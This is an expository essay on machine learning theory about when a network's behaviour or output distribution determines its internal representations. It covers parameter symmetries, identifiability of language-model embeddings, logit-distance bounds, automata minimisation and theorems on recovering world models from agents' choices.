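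Without noise, none of the changes to the networks raised the test error. The tests with noise, on networks from eight random starts, mostly matched the linear theory. Input noise harmed the changed networks more than the originals only when the change was to weights on unused input directions. Weight noise harmed those networks no more than the originals, but it did more harm to networks with scaled, nuisance or duplicated neurons. Of these three, the networks with duplicated neurons were harmed least by weight noise, because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

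### How much room the function leaves

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues extend the theory to non-linear networks with one hidden layer. One of their tasks is XOR, or two-bit parity, where the answer is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons from random starting weights and found six main solutions, which fall into two families. Networks from different families had nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices.

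These families solve the same task with different functions. A pair constructed by hand shows how that can be. Writing r(z) for max(0, z), let

A(x₁, x₂) = r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂ − x₁)

B(x₁, x₂) = r(x₁ + x₂) − 2r(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Networks A and B both give the right answer for all four pairs of bits, but for the input (½, ½), A gives 0 and B gives 1. In A, the pairs 10 and 01 activate different hidden neurons, producing the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), while in B both pairs produce (1, 0).

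Adding a third neuron to A, with activity r(10x₁ + 10x₂) and an outgoing weight of 0, changes the similarity matrix without changing the output for any input. The hidden vectors for 10 and 01 become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Theiss and colleagues used this method to build networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices.

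More hidden neurons allow a wider range of such changes, up to a limit that, for ReLU networks, does not depend on the function. Suppose a network is compared with a brain recording on 100 images of at least 99 pixels each. Barring special coincidences among the images, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to bring the correlation between the two similarity matrices arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 without changing any output.

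A neuron with no outgoing weight does not seem to be part of a representation in the strict sense, because no later step uses its activity. This limits what the result proves. A ReLU neuron switches on across a boundary in the space of inputs, and the network's output normally bends there. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under all the symmetries they consider, every boundary where the output bends keeps at least one neuron. To that extent the function determines what the network uses, but it doesn't determine the similarity matrix, because scaling changes the activity of neurons that the output depends on. The limit also doesn't affect the identity example, where the fragile network uses both of its hidden neurons.

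A preference for small weights can also remove this freedom. If a neuron's incoming weights have length p and its outgoing weights have length q, multiplying the incoming weights by a and dividing the outgoing weights by a makes their sum of squares a²p² + q²/a². This sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, so minimizing it fixes a. A nuisance neuron adds to the sum without affecting the output, so the smallest solution omits it. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which all functionally equivalent networks with minimum weight norm have the same similarity matrix, however many neurons they have. All six XOR solutions meet these conditions.

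There are also networks whose function determines nearly all of their internal structure. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) study deep ReLU networks with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in every hidden layer. They prove that every such architecture has a whole region of possible weights where the function determines the weights up to swapping and rescaling neurons. Someone who knew the architecture of one of these networks and its outputs for all possible inputs could in principle work out every neuron except for its scale. The similarity matrix would still be undetermined, because it depends on those scales.

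The word "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, so the theorem doesn't imply that most weight settings are like this. They also find regions where the weights can vary in further ways without changing the function, even though no smaller version of the network could compute it. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) estimated how often networks with random weights have no symmetries besides swaps and scaling. Such networks seemed to become rarer with depth and more common as the input dimension and the width grew together. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), nobody yet has a general description of the symmetries of ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer.

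Grillo and Montúfar recount that in 1994 Charles Fefferman gave conditions under which the outputs of a network built from tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, determine its architecture and weights, except that neurons can be swapped and the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can be flipped. Neither change affects the similarity matrix, so among networks that satisfy the conditions, the function also determines that matrix.

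### Sameness as shared information

One can also ignore geometry and compare only the information that two representations contain. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, do this with conditional mutual information. I(A; B | C) is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already has C, and it is 0 when B adds nothing. Let X be the input, Y the correct answer to a task, and Z₁ and Z₂ two representations of X. They call the representations functionally similar for the task if

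I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0,

and representationally similar if the same holds with X in place of Y. Despite the word "similar", both definitions require the information to be exactly the same.

Representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer is a function of the input. If neither representation adds information about the input X to what the other contains, neither can add information about an answer that X determines. The converse is false, because the memories of the counter and the switch for parity contain the same information about the answer but not about the string.

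"Function" here has the unusual meaning of what an ideal readout could extract from a representation, whatever the network outputs. Networks with the same representation therefore have the same function in this sense. Braun and colleagues say that such networks can compute different functions, but they are referring to the networks' behaviour. For example, if W₁ stays the same in the identity network and a new W₂ swaps the two outputs, the network's behaviour changes, but the representation and everything one could extract from it stay the same.

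The two identity networks count as representationally similar under the basic definition, because one can calculate either hidden vector from the other. Almudévar and Ortega therefore add a version that counts only usable information, meaning what a specified family of predictors can extract. The two networks still count as the same if all linear maps are allowed, but they differ if only rotations and uniform scaling are allowed, since these can't turn a right angle into a six-degree angle. This version requires stating which maps are allowed, a choice that similarity scores usually leave implicit.

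They tested the one-way relation on 58 trained image classifiers, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. To measure functional similarity, they trained a simple map from a layer of one network into the later layers of another and checked how much accuracy remained. Functional similarity was almost always high when representational similarity was close to its maximum, but it was also often high when representational similarity was low. The classifiers were all of broadly the same type, and none were transformers.

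### What training finds

Most of these results show only that certain solutions exist. The analysis by Braun and colleagues deliberately leaves out how training might reach them, and they produced the elephant patterns by optimising for them directly. When they trained a digit classifier from small starting weights, its similarity matrix reflected the digit classes until they changed it. They also point to evidence that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards solutions with small norms even without a penalty on large weights. If that tendency is strong enough, separately trained networks could have closely matching representations even though the function does not require it.

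Some researchers expect networks to develop similar representations because harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. Theiss and colleagues argue that this need not hold for networks with spare neurons, because the range of possible similarity matrices grows with width, and developers tend to use larger networks for harder tasks. If large models do converge on similar representations, something besides task difficulty must help explain it.

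The XOR experiment is direct evidence that ordinary training can produce quite different representations for the same task. But those networks had two hidden neurons and only four possible training inputs. The two families of networks disagreed on inputs between those four, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce different representations in networks that give the same output for every input.

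## When does a model's output distribution fix its representation?

A hidden layer can vary without changing the model's output if later weights can compensate. Only one step follows the last layer of a language model, and it is so simple that the model's output probabilities determine the layer's activity up to a linear map. Behaviour here means the exact probability of every possible next word after every possible text, which is far more than anyone learns by reading what a model writes.

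### The last step of a language model

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. As *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) sets out, every layer produces its own pattern of activity for a text x, but only the final layer's pattern enters the formula for the next token. This pattern is the embedding f(x), a list of M numbers. The model also stores M numbers for each token y, called the token's unembedding g(y). Multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results gives the dot product f(x)·g(y), or logit, and the probability of y after x is

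p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many image classifiers compute their output probabilities the same way, with class labels in place of tokens.

In 2021 Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved that two models of this form with the same probabilities have the same embeddings up to a linear map, under a condition that the proof brings out. Choose any token y₀ as a reference. Dividing p(y | x) by p(y₀ | x) cancels Z(x), and taking the logarithm leaves

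log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Now take another model, with embedding f′ and unembedding g′, also of length M. If it gives the same probabilities, it gives the same log-ratios, so

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

There is one such equation for each token y. Choose M tokens, and let L be the square matrix whose columns are the differences g(y) − g(y₀) for those tokens. Let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the other model. The M equations then become

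Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x),

and if L is invertible,

f(x) = Af′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

A depends only on the unembeddings, so the same matrix works for every text. If the embeddings f(x) span all M dimensions, A must also be invertible, because otherwise every Af′(x) would lie in a lower-dimensional space. The matrix (Aᵀ)⁻¹ then relates the unembedding differences of the two models.

The list Lᵀf(x) consists of log-ratios of probabilities, so anyone with access to the probabilities could calculate it. The embedding is that list in different coordinates, which makes the theorem less surprising. The theorem is still quite general, because its proof uses no facts about how either model computes its embedding. The two models could have different architectures and numbers of layers.

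The output probabilities allow only linear differences between the two models' embeddings. But as with the two networks that copy their input, the matrix A can change angles and distances, so the probabilities do not determine which texts have similar embeddings.

### The diversity condition

The proof needs M tokens for which L is invertible and embeddings that spread over all M dimensions. Together these requirements are the diversity condition. Meeting it takes at least M + 1 tokens, counting the reference token. An image classifier with ten classes and a final layer of 512 neurons cannot meet it, because the nine differences from the reference class span at most nine dimensions.

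Language models typically have more than enough tokens to meet this condition. The smallest of the original Llama 3 models, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Its unembeddings would fail the condition only if all of their differences lay in a space of fewer than 4,096 dimensions, which is very unlikely unless something in training caused it. A more plausible problem is that the differences barely extend in some directions. The matrix L is then invertible, but its inverse contains very large numbers, which would magnify any small disagreement between the two models.

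The theorem would also link training inputs to representations if models learned the distribution of their training text exactly. Two such models trained on the same text would have the same probabilities, and therefore the same embeddings up to a linear map, whatever their inductive biases. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models may not learn the distribution exactly in practice. A fixed M limits which distributions a model can express. The formula also gives every sequence some probability, because an exponential is never zero, whereas some sequences never occur in real text.

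### What survives without the condition

Marconato and colleagues also removed the theorem's diversity condition and its requirement that both embeddings have the same length. An embedding affects the probabilities only through its dot products with unembedding differences, so part of it may have no effect. Suppose M = 3, every embedding has the form (a, b, 0), and every unembedding difference has the form (c, 0, d). Their dot product is ac, so neither b nor d affects any probability.

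In general, one can project each embedding onto the directions that contribute to the dot products, and do the same for the unembedding differences. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have the same output distribution exactly when suitably matched invertible linear maps relate one model's projections to the other's. Both models must then have the same number of contributing dimensions, called the effective complexity, so the distribution determines this number. In the example, the effective complexity is 1, and a model with M = 1 could produce the same probabilities.

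The leftover number b could be anything, such as the length of the text. A probe would then find the length in this model's embedding but might not find it in an equivalent model's. But b, like the activity of a neuron with no outgoing weights, is not part of a representation in the strict sense.

The extended theorem helps explain why researchers keep finding linear patterns in language models. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues asked whether such a pattern, if found in one model, must hold in every model with the same output distribution.

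For parallel unembeddings, the answer depends on a fact about probabilities. Two such differences are parallel, within the directions that count, exactly when some fixed non-zero number β satisfies

log [p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x)] = β log [p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x)]

for every text x. Models with the same distribution agree on whether this is true. They need not agree on whether the differences are parallel in the remaining directions, since those have no effect on the outputs.

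A more complex pattern involves a text s followed by a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model is linear for this question if, in the directions relevant to the answer, the embedding of s followed by q equals a fixed matrix times the embedding of s alone, plus a fixed vector. A linear probe on the embedding of s can then give the odds of "yes" against "no" that the model would produce if q were added. Marconato and colleagues prove that if this property involves only directions that count, which diversity guarantees, then either every model with a given distribution has it or none does.

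Real models have more linear structure than this requires. Differences between their vectors often look parallel when plotted along the directions where the vectors vary most. Large distortions in the directions that don't affect the output would have hidden this pattern. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold for those models, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours solutions without such distortions. Their theorem does not explain why the linear patterns arise.

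### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models never have exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem is of practical use only if nearly equal probabilities give nearly equal embeddings. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input x, it is

KL = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)],

where the sum runs over all tokens or labels y. One then averages it over inputs. It is zero only if the distributions are the same. If the training data come from p, it is also the amount by which the expected loss of p′ exceeds the lowest possible value, so ordinary training tries to make it small.

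We can compare the embeddings by their mean canonical correlation. This method first finds the linear combination of each embedding's entries that gives the highest correlation between the two. It then repeats the search, each time requiring the new pair to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the M correlations. The result is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the embeddings and 0 if they have no linear relation.

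The two measures can give different results, as in this example with five equally common labels and M = 2. In model A, the unembeddings point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with the labels in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 around it. Each input's embedding has length 1 and points to the corner of its correct label. Model B is the same except that the order is 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. Each label's embeddings have moved with its unembedding, so both models give the correct label the same probability. That probability is about 0.79 if the unembeddings have length 3 and over 0.9999 if they have length 18.

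The models agree on the most likely label for each input but rank the other labels differently. For an input with label 0, model A ranks labels 1 and 4 next, while model B ranks 3 and 2 next. As the unembeddings get longer, the probabilities of all the other labels shrink towards zero, so the KL divergence between the models falls from 0.65 at length 3 to 0.00016 at length 18. Yet the mean canonical correlation is exactly 0 at every length, because no linear map can even partly reproduce the reordering.

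Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), used a construction that permutes clusters of embeddings to prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings remain far from linearly related. In their numerical version, increasing the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed near 0.001. A model can therefore come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss and still have a representation dissimilar to that of a model that achieves it.

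The problem is that the proof of the exact theorem needs the log-ratios of M tokens to match, however improbable the tokens are. The KL divergence weights each log-ratio by the token's probability, so mismatches on improbable tokens barely affect it. The construction exploits this by making the model nearly certain of every answer. Language models' representations are probably more constrained, because ordinary text often leaves several next words plausible, but most of a large vocabulary is still very improbable after any given text.

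Nielsen and colleagues also report results for two networks trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with two-dimensional representations. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the construction, because the networks could have reached similar losses by making different mistakes. Both were far from perfect, since a loss of 1.19 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.30 for the correct class. The result shows that networks with similar losses can have dissimilar representations, but not that networks with similar output probabilities can.

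### A distance that does control the representation

In the same paper, Nielsen and colleagues defined a different distance between output distributions, for which closeness does imply similar representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned distributions that were closer by this distance and representations that were more similar. This is compatible with the result of Theiss and colleagues on spare neurons, because their result concerns which hidden representations are possible, not the final ones that training produces.

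A sequel uses the logit distance, which is easier to state. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, first shift each input's logits so that they average zero, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The squared logit distance d² is then the sum of squared differences between the two models' logits, averaged over inputs. They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ),

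where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the least variable of the M directions in which they vary. If d² is 1% of Mμ, the correlation is at least 0.99. In the pentagon example d is √5 times the length of the unembeddings, so it rises from 6.7 to 40.2 while the KL divergence falls. There d² is always twice Mμ, and the bound correctly promises nothing.

Nielsen and colleagues show that the KL divergence also bounds the logit distance d if no probability is below some floor τ, with d² at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. But with 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/100,000 because the probabilities add up to 1, so the multiplier is at least 53 million. The bound is informative only when the KL divergence is about as small as τ. In real models the lowest probabilities are usually far below 1/100,000, which makes the multiplier even larger.

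They tested the difference with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. On synthetic data with seven labels, students trained to minimise either the KL divergence or the squared logit distance all reached 99.9% accuracy, but their mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the KL students had an accuracy of 48% and a correlation of 0.52, and the logit students had an accuracy of 49% and a correlation of 0.76.

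Another test used pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes such as crest colour. The teachers learned both, with 91% accuracy on the class and 92% on the attribute, according to the poster for *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026). The KL students classified the birds as well as their teachers did, but a linear probe on their embeddings identified the attribute barely better than chance (3%). For students trained on a variant of the logit distance, the probe was only 17 percentage points less accurate than for the teachers. So a student can match its teacher's answers but lose nearly all the linearly readable information about something else the teacher learned.

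These experiments don't isolate the effect of the KL divergence as cleanly as the pentagon example does. On the synthetic and bird data, the logit students ended up closer to their teachers even when measured by KL divergence, so the KL students had not matched their teachers' probabilities as well as they could have. The experiments still show that the choice of training objective affects the representation in ways that don't show up in accuracy.

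There is less direct evidence about language models. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The best linear map between the copies' representations left an average error of 13% of the diameter of the representation space. The best rotation or reflection left 15%, and the best reordering of the neurons left 22%. They call the linear alignment excellent, which seems too strong. Two image models trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures agreed much more closely, with 4% error after a linear map.

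### Earlier layers

The theorems about log-ratios concern only the final embedding. Earlier layers affect the output through non-linear steps, so their activity need not be a linear function of any log-ratios, and the output distribution need not fix their representations. This matters for research on world models because researchers often look for them in a network's middle layers.

Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers, at the price of an assumption about the layers that follow. Suppose that those layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. (L is now a number, and no longer the matrix of unembedding differences.) If all the best solutions to the training task have the same outputs, then their representations at the earlier layer agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

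ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model. When L = 0, the later layers preserve small distances exactly. Two representations that lead to the same outputs must then have the same distances as each other, and only rigid movements are left. The fragile network that copied its input fails the assumption badly, because its readout turned a hidden distance of 0.1 into an output distance of 1.41.

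The guarantee weakens quickly as L grows. A distortion of 1% makes the square root 0.14, and 10% makes it 0.46. Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction on pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, trained on handwritten digits. They limited the distortion by their choice of non-linear step, and the representations in each pair matched more closely when the distortion was smaller.

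They acknowledge that the assumption is hard to check in large networks, but argue that several common training techniques push networks towards satisfying it. The assumption seems demanding for a language model, because the later layers presumably discard details of the text that don't affect the next token. If two texts differ only in such details, the distance between their representations would shrink to zero. There is now a guarantee for earlier layers, but nobody has shown that it applies to the middle layers of a large language model.

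*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) proves that if two language models have similar logits at every position in a text, then each input token has a similar influence on the output in both. The proof assumes that this influence changes smoothly and fades with distance, and that the next token depends enough on the one just before it. The result would be trivial for models that compute exactly the same function of the vectors encoding their input, because equal functions have equal derivatives. The new part is that it still holds when the logits are only close. But a token's influence on the output depends only on the overall function, so two models could match exactly in this respect and still organise their middle layers differently.

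## How much of a world model can be recovered from behaviour alone?

An observer who cannot identify the activity in a network's middle layers may still recover part of its world model. If a system's outputs depend on the position in a game or the layout of a city, enough outputs should reveal that position or layout, however the system represents it internally. Automata theory makes this idea precise for simple machines, and a theorem from 2025 extends it to agents that pursue goals.

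### The smallest machine with a given behaviour

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a finite set of states. It reads a string one token at a time, and its current state and the next token determine which state it moves to. Its answer at any point depends only on its current state. The parity switch is an automaton with two states.

Suppose we know a machine's answer to every possible string. We put two strings in the same group if their answers match, and still match whenever we add the same continuation to both. If the machine reports whether the number of 1s is odd or even, 1 and 111 belong together, because after any continuation both totals are odd or both are even. We can then build a new machine with one state for each group. When it reads a token, it moves from the group of the string so far to the group of that string with the token added. The new machine gives the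 same answer as the original on every string, and we can build it without looking inside the original.

Any automaton with the same behaviour must be in different states after strings from different groups, because if it were in the same state, it would respond to every continuation in the same way. It therefore needs at least one state per group, and if it has exactly one per group, it is our machine with the states renamed. Behaviour on all possible strings thus identifies the smallest machine, up to the names of its states. This is the core of the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s.

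Behaviour does not identify the actual machine, which for parity could be the switch or the counter. But we can always work out the smallest machine's state from the actual machine's state, as we can work out the parity from the counter's total. Behaviour therefore determines the minimum set of distinctions that a machine must keep, but not what further distinctions it keeps, or in what form.

An observer can test only finitely many strings. Edward Moore, who studied automata through their inputs and outputs alone, proved in 1956 that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have given the same results. Behaviour can be far more informative when the observer also knows a limit on the number of states. If two automata have at most n states each and agree on every string of up to 2n − 2 tokens, they agree on all strings. An observer who knows that a parity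 machine has at most two states can therefore determine its answers to all strings from just seven, those for the strings of up to two bits (counting the empty one). Without that limit, even 2,046 answers fit both the switch and the table.

We can infer less about a transformer from the minimum, because a transformer keeps its activations for every earlier token and can use all of them at each step. It can therefore distinguish any two strings without summarising either as a state.

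### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that act on an environment. When an agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. They define a world model as the full list of these probabilities, also called a transition model. They assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent always sees the current one, and that it can get from any state to any other.

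An agent here is a policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history and returns the next action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then getting a certain outcome at the next step, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives, so a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine in a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. For example, an agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent.

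Richens and colleagues recover P by giving the agent either-or goals in which the better alternative depends on P. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability P, and that the goal involves 25 presses. The agent can aim for the door to open at most k times or more than k times. It must commit to one of these with its first action, taking a for "at most k" or b for "more than k", so that action shows which outcome the agent treats as more likely.

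The best agent picks whichever alternative is more probable, which is usually "more than k" when k is 0 and "at most k" when k is 24. The choice switches near the median number of openings, which is close to 25P. We can therefore estimate P by asking the agent about each k in turn and dividing the first k at which it picks "at most k" by 25.

If P is 0.5, the chance of at most 11 openings is 0.345, the chance of at most 12 is exactly 0.5, and the chance of at most 13 is 0.655. A perfect agent switches at 12 or 13, so the estimate of P is 0.48 or 0.52. An agent with δ = 0.5 may pick the worse alternative if it is at least half as likely as the better one. This agent can switch anywhere from 11 to 14, which gives an estimate between 0.44 and 0.56.

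The theorem covers every transition in any such environment. If P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each press counts as two sub-goals (taking the action and getting the outcome) and the opening move adds one, so a goal with 25 presses has depth 51. For P = 0.5, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1 when δ = 0 and √(0.5/25), or about 0.14, when δ = 0.5. The errors in the example are smaller, at most 0.02 and 0.06 respectively, because the proof uses a general inequality that is rarely tight.

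For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate still reveals a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1 if it does so at depth 501. Relative to the probability being estimated, the bound is much weaker for rare events. At depth 51 with no failures, a transition with a probability of 0.01 has an error bound of 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about it.

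Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes put no limit on any single transition probability. Suppose a left and a right button both open the door with probability P, and the agent always presses the left one. This is optimal whether P is 0.1 or 0.9. More generally, one-step choices can show that one action is at least as likely as another to bring about an outcome, but not how likely either is. The deeper goals provide this information because they involve comparing a number of successes with a threshold that the observer can vary.

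Richens and colleagues tested a simplified method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents for each record length, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the shortest records and shallowest goals, and 0.031 for the longest records and goals of depth 200 or more. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the method still worked.

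Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents rather than the method. With 500 steps of experience, raising the goal depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action 100 times on average. A probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

However, the agents were explicitly model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its record and used them to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the method can extract an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but not that an agent built without a model would develop one.

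### Random and short-sighted agents

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see the whole state of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that act partly at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half. The chances of the two alternatives in these either-or goals add up to 1, so an agent that flips a coin succeeds half the time. That is at least half the best possible rate, yet its choices contain no information about P.

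The guarantee is also weaker for agents that randomise. For 25 attempts and P = 0.5, the new bound is about 0.18 at δ = 0, compared with 0.1 for an agent that never randomises. At δ = 0.4 it is about 0.28, compared with 0.13.

The original goals are also extremely long when written out, because "at most k openings" stands for every order in which those openings could occur. With 25 attempts, the two alternatives together cover 2²⁵ sequences, or about 34 million. Cifuentes proves that goals with just two sequences are enough, and these are much like the goals in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. One such goal is to get the outcome once or else avoid it m times in a row. If P is 0.2, the best agent prefers avoidance up to m = 7, because 0.8⁷ is about 0.21, and the outcome from m = 8, because 0.8⁸ is about 0.17. From that switch alone, an observer can infer that P is between about 0.188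 and 0.204.

The theorem also holds for hidden states, even if they all look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so after its first action the agent can move at random and will eventually make all the required attempts, without needing to find out where it is. It only has to choose the right first action, which requires P and some arithmetic.

An agent can thus satisfy the theorem without a state model, meaning something that tracks the current state. The either-or goals test the agent's knowledge of probabilities more than its skill at navigating. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalised for slowness. If the goals concerned what the agent observes rather than the hidden states, even an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world.

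### Information in the policy or a part of the agent?

Some older theorems are weaker than they seem and do not establish that a successful agent must have a world model. The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often summarised as "anything that controls a system must be a model of it". Richens and colleagues point out that it shows only that a controller that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way, and the response could be the same in every state. Leonard Savage's theorem of decision theory assigns beliefs and preferences to an agent whose choices are consistent enough, but those beliefs need not be true, and one may be able to assign beliefs even to a policy that picks actions at random. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is stronger because it recovers the environment's actual probabilities.

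The agent need not have an internal part that represents those probabilities. It could be a lookup table, like Block's machine, that stores the right action for every goal and history. The recovery method would work perfectly on this table, although none of its entries is a probability. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, since they claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

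They add that the model must be encoded in a network's activity, because the activity determines the policy. But in the door example, the estimate of P comes from 25 separate goals. For each goal, the network only has to determine whether more than k openings are more likely than not. The value of P can therefore be recovered from the pattern of the network's answers even if it is absent from the network's activity on every run. A probe, by contrast, looks for a variable in the activity that one input produces.

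A better argument for an internal model is that a complete table would be too large to build, as with Block's machine. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that handles them all with a reasonable amount of memory must compute its answers from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. Like the earlier argument from memory, this one relies on a fact about the internals, and it is weaker for agents that handle only the goals the proof needs. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so with 25 thresholds for each, a table of 50,000 entries would be enough for such an agent.

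Richens and colleagues compare their method with interpretability research, which looks for world models in a network's activity. Their method works on agents whose weights are private. It also uses no trained probe, which rules out the objection that the probe learned the model instead of the agent. And it recovers how states change, while most probes recover only the present state. But it can miss knowledge that a probe would find, because an agent with an accurate model may plan badly with it. It also requires an agent that can take unusual goals as input and perform well on them.

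They also suggest that using interventions to establish a world model risks circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to an altered internal state means assuming it already has a causal model. This seems too strong, since the experiment can fail to produce a sensible response, so the researcher doesn't have to assume one.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

The theorems assume near-optimal behaviour on a demanding set of tasks. Researchers usually test much less. With a network trained on a board game, for instance, they may only check whether its next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem to show what such a check can miss.

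"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" gives the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but its next move is guaranteed to be legal in more than 99% of all states, because so few states have a full column. Two different boards may allow the same moves until enough discs have been dropped to fill a column. If a network's next-token predictions were exactly right after every sequence, its longer continuations would be right too, but a network can be nearly right about the next token without having any model of the board.

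Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. One measure tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Another tests whether, given two sequences that lead to different states, the network finds the shortest continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Both measures need only the network's output probabilities. A continuation counts as ruled out if its probability falls below a threshold.

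Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, whose street map they treated as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained separate networks on shortest routes, shortest routes with random variation, and random walks. Nearly 100% of the networks' next turns were legal, and the networks could usually find the shortest route between two intersections. Their internal activity also seemed to encode the current location. But the measures based on continuations showed that the networks were far from recovering the street map. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted a network's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. The networks also handled detours badly.

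The reconstruction procedure would draw a map even for a network that used none, so the map is not a picture of anything inside the network. The inconsistent continuations are better evidence. If a network allows different routes onward after two journeys to the same corner, its outputs can't depend only on which corner it has reached. Behaviour can therefore disprove that a network relies on the true state alone, though good behaviour on a finite test can't prove it. A network with inconsistent continuations could still represent its location but let other details of the journey affect its outputs.

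### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a network can reuse what it has learned. Unlike an ordinary probe, their "inductive bias probe" does not read the network's internal activity. They fine-tune a trained network (train it a little further) on a small data set whose answers depend only on the supposed state of the world, then look at its answers to new inputs. If the network works with that state, it should tend to give the same answer to inputs that share a state and different answers to inputs that don't.

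Testing how a network responds to fine-tuning goes beyond observing its behaviour in the strict sense, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Two functionally equivalent networks can therefore respond differently to fine-tuning, just as they can to noise in their weights.

Vafa and colleagues' main example is a transformer with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets will be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. They then fine-tuned it on 100 data sets of 100 examples each, in which the answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

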